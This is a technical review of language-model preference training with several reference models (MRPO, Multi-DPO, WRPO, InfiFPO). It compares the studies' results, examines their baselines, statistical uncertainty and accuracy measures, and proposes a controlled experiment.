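Le and colleagues trained two policies with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. One policy started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the other from a Mistral model of the same size. Each policy used its own starting model as its first reference and the other policy's starting model as its second. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs for the first three datasets and three runs for the others.

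| Dataset (training pairs) | Llama, DPO | Llama, MRPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, general (364) | 93.9 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| S2, AI topics (502) | 94.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| S3, maths (2,178) | 54.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| HelpSteer (8,100) | 68.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 69.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Nectar (164,000) | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

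MRPO is ahead in all twelve comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. The individual differences are less certain. On UltraFeedback with Llama, the standard deviation across runs was 0.9 points for DPO and 2.9 for MRPO, so the 3.1-point gain is about as large as the spread among the MRPO runs. Le and colleagues call a difference statistically significant when it is at least half a standard deviation. With three runs per method, two identical methods would reach that threshold more than half the time.

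The gains average 4.0 points for the Llama policy and 1.2 for the Mistral policy. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral being the stronger model on these tasks, which makes it more helpful as a second reference. If so, the quality of the added reference may matter more than the number of references.

GPT-4o also compared the two models' answers, each up to 200 tokens long, to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 300 from AlpacaEval 2. On HH-RLHF, it rated the MRPO model's answer better 45.0% of the time and the DPO model's 31.3%; the rest were ties. On AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 24.0% and 15.3%. Both differences are unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts (p is about 0.007 and 0.02), but the comparison does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

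In a third test, they fine-tuned all the parameters on UltraFeedback and measured the average score on six standard benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. The results with two references and those for TinyLlama come from Le and colleagues' preprint.

| Policy | Before training | DPO | MRPO, two references | MRPO, three references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
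| Llama 2 7B | 48.9 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 54.0 | – | 55.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 | – |

(The paper gives 51.0 for the untrained Llama model, but its six scores average 48.9.)

Using three references improves on DPO by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but Le and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs. Most of the improvement comes from a few benchmarks. With Mistral, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose by 6.8 points, while the average across the other five benchmarks fell slightly. With Llama, most of the gain came from a 5.8-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

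The Qwen policy's results suggest another explanation, that MRPO may have helped partly by changing the policy less than DPO did. DPO lowered the policy's scores on three of the six benchmarks, while MRPO kept them within 0.2 points of the untrained model's on four. A larger β or shorter training might also limit the change with a single reference, but Le and colleagues report no search over β for either method.

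### Single references against mixtures of seven

Wu and Echarghaoui's Qwen policy was much smaller, with 0.5 billion parameters. The seven references, which had up to 14 billion parameters, were the starting model, two larger Qwen models, and one model each from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. Each run made one pass through 5,000 pairs. Wu and Echarghaoui also used LoRA, with a learning rate ten times that of Le and colleagues.

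The experiments compared DPO policies trained with each of seven references alone against policies trained with mixtures of all seven under several weighting schemes. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven single-reference policies had higher average accuracy than every mixture. On UltraFeedback, the only mixture to beat all six of those policies was Multi-DPO with weights based on validation accuracy, and its lead was small compared with the error bars. The policy trained with the seventh reference, Phi-3-Medium, was the worst on both datasets.

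These results are hard to interpret because every mixture included Phi-3, while only one of the seven single-reference runs did. The mixtures may have lost because they included one harmful reference, not because they used several. The best weighting scheme kept Phi-3's share small and the schemes that let it dominate did badly, which fits this explanation.

It could also explain why Multi-DPO generally did as well as MRPO or better. A bad reference can contribute no more than its own weight to Multi-DPO's update on a pair, but MRPO's harmonic rule sets no such limit. Wu and Echarghaoui could have tested this explanation by mixing only the other six references, but they used all seven in every mixture.

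The close results for the other six references are also only weak evidence that the choice of reference doesn't matter, because with β = 0.1 and per-token averages, training with a good reference or a mediocre one would produce almost the same policy.

### The runs that diverged

Wu and Echarghaoui omitted the UltraFeedback runs with invalid gradients from their chart of results, but they are inconsistent about which methods failed. In the main results and the chart's caption, they list Le and colleagues' confidence weights and the previous-batch confidence weights. In a later paragraph, they instead list confidence weights and validation-accuracy weights, and say that both failed with MRPO and with Multi-DPO.

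The later paragraph must be wrong about validation accuracy, since the scheme it names had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback when used with Multi-DPO. It probably names the wrong scheme, because according to the description of the methods, previous-batch confidence failed there. The appendix on instability doesn't settle which scheme was meant, because it discusses the two losses without naming any weighting scheme.

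A fault in how the failed schemes calculated their weights is a more likely cause than the soft minimum or the conflicting gradients that Wu and Echarghaoui blame. Both failed schemes calculated their weights from training batches during the run. Training with validation-confidence weights finished, even though it used the same seven references and the same two losses and also gave Phi-3 most of the weight.

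Wu and Echarghaoui count these failures as poor performance by the original MRPO method. The failures show that this implementation was unreliable on longer responses, but we can't tell from a run that stops after five batches how good the resulting policy would have been.

### Two measures of accuracy

Both studies report accuracy on held-out pairs but measure different things. Le and colleagues count a pair as correct if the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, that is, if the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. The reference margin comes from the starting model for DPO and from the virtual reference for MRPO.

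Suppose the policy's margin on a pair is +2, the starting model's margin is +4 and the virtual reference's margin is +1. The same policy is then wrong on this pair under DPO's measure and correct under MRPO's. Part of MRPO's higher accuracy could therefore come from measuring against a different reference.

The same problem affects their other main statistic, the average difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback with Llama, it was 0.70 for DPO and 0.82 for MRPO, or 7.0 and 8.2 nats after dividing by β = 0.1. Two identical policies would produce this gap if the virtual reference's log-probability margins between chosen and rejected responses were on average 1.2 nats lower than the starting model's.

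The bias could also go the other way. If Mistral favours the chosen responses more strongly than Llama does, the virtual margins may be higher, and the measure would understate MRPO's advantage. Scoring both trained policies against the same reference would remove the uncertainty without any new training.

Wu and Echarghaoui measure ranking accuracy by comparing only the policy's own average log-probabilities for the two responses. This measure does not use a reference, so it is applied in the same way to all methods. However, the β sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan showed that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's answers, and Wu and Echarghaoui neither ran benchmarks nor had anyone judge the answers.

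The most useful evidence from the two studies is therefore Le and colleagues' GPT-4o comparison and benchmark scores. Both favour MRPO, by modest amounts.

### Other differences between the studies

The policies differ in size by a factor of 14. Small policies may benefit less from several references, since TinyLlama gained only 0.2 points over DPO in Le and colleagues' experiments. A policy half TinyLlama's size might gain nothing even if larger ones do. This would reconcile the two studies, but the only evidence for it is TinyLlama's small gain.

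The number of references is another possibility. Le and colleagues' benchmarks include MRPO with three references, although Wu and Echarghaoui say that its performance with more than two was untested because the published code supports only two. The third reference raised the average by 0.7 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Llama. These gains don't suggest that adding references soon becomes harmful, but they don't rule out problems with seven, especially if one is faulty.

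The studies also tested different versions of MRPO. Le and colleagues, who designed the method, clipped whole-response log-probabilities. Wu and Echarghaoui used per-token averages, apparently without clipping, so their study does not test MRPO as designed.

The choices made in both studies, though, left ordinary references little influence, so it is less likely that pooled knowledge caused the gains in the first or that conflicts between references caused the losses in the second.

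Dataset size is a less likely explanation. Wu and Echarghaoui used fewer pairs than there are in Le and colleagues' large datasets, but MRPO's largest gain came on S3, which has only 2,178 pairs. Neither study tuned β separately for each method. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment.

### Learning from other models' responses

Another model can also contribute by writing responses. *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with WRPO, which keeps a single frozen reference and never uses the other models' probabilities.

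Their policy was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 instruction-tuned model. Ten open models with 9 to 236 billion parameters each wrote five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback, and a reward model picked the best of the fifty. The policy also wrote its own responses, from which the reward model picked the best and the worst. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the policy's worst response as the rejected one, but the reward for the chosen side is a mixture:

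a × implicit reward of the other models' best response + (1 − a) × implicit reward of the policy's own best response

The coefficient a rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. Before this training, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the other models' best responses to a third of the prompts. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores with and without that fine-tuning.

| Source of the chosen response | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
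|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Other models only | 25.9 | 49.6 |
| The policy only (ordinary DPO) | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Both (WRPO) | 51.7 | 55.9 |

WRPO beat DPO by 5.2 points when both started from the same fine-tuned model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, WRPO scored 46.2 and DPO scored 40.2. On MT-Bench, which tests conversations, their scores were almost equal.

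Using stronger models' responses as the only chosen responses, without the initial fine-tuning, left the score no higher than before training. Yang and colleagues found that the policy gave these responses much lower probabilities than its own responses. A policy can separate such pairs by style without learning what makes the better answer good. Fine-tuning on the other models' responses first, and giving them only a small share of the reward, avoided most of this problem.

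The score also rose with the number of other models, from 48.9 with one to 52.3 with two, 53.5 with five and 55.9 with ten. With one other model, WRPO did worse than ordinary DPO. Part of the rise may come from choosing among more responses, since the best of fifty is usually better than the best of five. Taking fifty responses from one strong model would show how much the variety of models adds.

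Responses can provide more useful information than reference scores. The scores change only a pair's weight in the DPO loss, while a new response changes the direction of the update by giving the policy a different text to make more likely. If no response in the dataset contains a particular solution to a maths problem, the policy can't learn it directly from a reference through the DPO loss, even if that reference could generate it.

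### Using both responses and probabilities

*InfiFPO* (2025) combines both sources of information in a larger experiment. The policy was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the five added references included a coding specialist and a maths specialist, each applied only to data from its own field. All six models wrote responses to 150,000 prompts, and a reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4 on the best responses for half of the prompts and used the other half for preference training.

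The method starts from the geometric rule, the exact solution that Aminian and colleagues also derived. It divides log-probabilities by response length, clips the scores, and then uses only the reference whose score for a response differs most from the policy's, rather than averaging the references. The table gives the average score on eleven benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.95 |
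| Fine-tuning only | 81.57 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.67 |
| Fine-tuning, then WRPO | 82.80 |
| Fine-tuning, then InfiFPO with one added reference | 81.54 |
| Fine-tuning, then InfiFPO with three added references | 82.74 |
| Fine-tuning, then InfiFPO with five added references | 83.33 |

Fine-tuning and DPO with one reference raised the score by 2.72 points, about four fifths of the total gain. Both used pairs that already contained the other models' responses. Using those models as references added only 0.66 points, and it took three of them to match single-reference DPO.

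Even the 0.66 points may not come from the references' knowledge, because InfiFPO's clipping depends on the labels. The method replaces an added reference's score with the starting model's if the added reference scores the chosen response lower, or the rejected response higher, than the starting model does. The resulting reference margin can therefore be higher than the starting model's but never lower.

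Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response an average of −0.80 nats per token and the rejected one −0.75, while an added reference gives them −0.60 and −0.70. Clipping keeps the added reference's −0.60 but replaces its −0.70 with the starting model's −0.75, so the reference margin rises from −0.05 to +0.15 per token. At β = 2.5, the value in these experiments, the pair's starting weight rises from 0.5 to 0.622. If the added reference had given −0.90 and −0.65, clipping would have replaced both scores with the starting model's and left the weight at 0.5.

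InfiFPO therefore sets a higher target on pairs where another model supports the label, and ignores disagreement. This could be sensible, because agreement between models may indicate a reliable label. But SimPO also gains from a higher target, which it sets with a fixed margin and no other models. Comparing InfiFPO with a version of DPO that adds a fixed margin would show whether the extra references make a difference beyond raising the target.

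In further tests in the paper, the results depended on length normalisation and clipping. Without either, the average score was 79.51, lower than before any training. With normalisation alone, it was 82.86, only 0.19 points above DPO. Clipping added the remaining 0.47 points of the gain over DPO. If β stayed at 2.5 for the run without normalisation, that run was bound to score poorly, because a gap of only 2 nats between whole-response margins would push a pair's weight to 0.007 or 0.993.

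The same concern applies to the DPO baseline, which uses whole-response scores. The comparison with IPO is fairer because IPO already divides by length. Changing its reference in the same way raised the average from 82.38 to 83.15, which is reasonable evidence that the full procedure works slightly better than using the starting model as the reference. But the paper's main tables don't report variation between runs, so a difference of less than one point is uncertain.

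### What counts as a fair baseline

DPO with the starting model as its reference is the right baseline for testing whether a new method improves on standard practice. Testing whether several references are better than one also requires a DPO run with the added model as the sole reference, because that model alone might do as well as the combination or better. Liu, Liu and Cohan improved a Mistral policy using a single reference other than the starting model.

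The three studies that used several references ran different controls.

| | Le and colleagues | Wu and Echarghaoui | *InfiFPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the starting model as reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added models as sole references | No | All six | One of five, with clipping |
| Length normalisation in the DPO baseline | No | Yes | No, but IPO has it |
| Length normalisation with several references | No | Yes | Yes |
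| Clipping of references' scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests of the policy's answers | Benchmarks and GPT-4o | None | Benchmarks |

Wu and Echarghaoui ran the most useful set of baselines, but their settings meant that normal references could barely affect training. Le and colleagues have better evidence about the answers, and they say that MRPO produces a model that surpasses Llama and Mistral individually. However, they did not test DPO on the Llama policy with Mistral as its only reference, so we cannot tell whether the improvement comes from a better reference or from using more of them.

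A developer with several models could also start the policy from the best one. On Le and colleagues' benchmarks, the Llama policy reached 52.4 with three references, while the Mistral model scored 62.6 before any preference training and 65.0 after ordinary DPO. The two models are the same size, so the developer would gain far more by training Mistral than by using it to help train Llama. MRPO is more relevant when the better model is too large to deploy, but it produced almost no gain in the TinyLlama experiment, which covered that case.

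Giving every method the same settings also doesn't ensure a fair comparison. The best β can change a great deal with a different reference, as it did for Liu, Liu and Cohan, so a comparison at one fixed β could favour either one reference or several. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* could compare DPO with Hybrid-DPO cleanly under identical settings because both used the same reference.

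### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would train one policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of preference pairs, so that gains from better responses are not mistaken for gains from a better reference. The two additional reference models should have different strengths, such as mathematics and coding, because references with the same strengths add little to each other. Six versions of the training would separate the main explanations for any gain.

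| Reference | Possible explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The starting model | None (standard baseline) |
| The first added model alone | A better reference is enough |
| The second added model alone | A better reference is enough |
| The starting model plus a fixed extra margin | A higher target is enough |
| The starting model and a copy fine-tuned with another random seed | Averaging any two references is enough |
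| The starting model and both added models | Models with different strengths help |

The last two versions should use the geometric rule so that the reference weights have a predictable effect. All six should use length normalisation and no clipping. The researchers should tune β separately for each version on validation data, and check the added models' scores for faults before training.

The main results should come from benchmarks in each field and from judges who compare answers of similar length. Researchers could also report the policies' accuracy on held-out pairs, using the same reference-free measure for every version.

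The experiment needs more runs than the existing studies had. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true gain of 1 point four times out of five takes about 16 runs per version, or 96 in total. On the large datasets, Le and colleagues took two to three days to complete three LoRA runs on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 96 runs would take 64 to 96 processor-days, plus tuning time. Detecting a 54% win rate in the judged answers takes about 1,200 comparisons that don't end in a tie, whereas Le and colleagues had 229 on HH-RLHF and 118 on AlpacaEval 2.

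The mixture of all three models would have to beat the best single reference. The researchers should choose that reference on validation data before looking at the test results. If the mixture beats the starting model but not the best added model, a developer should use that added model alone as the reference.
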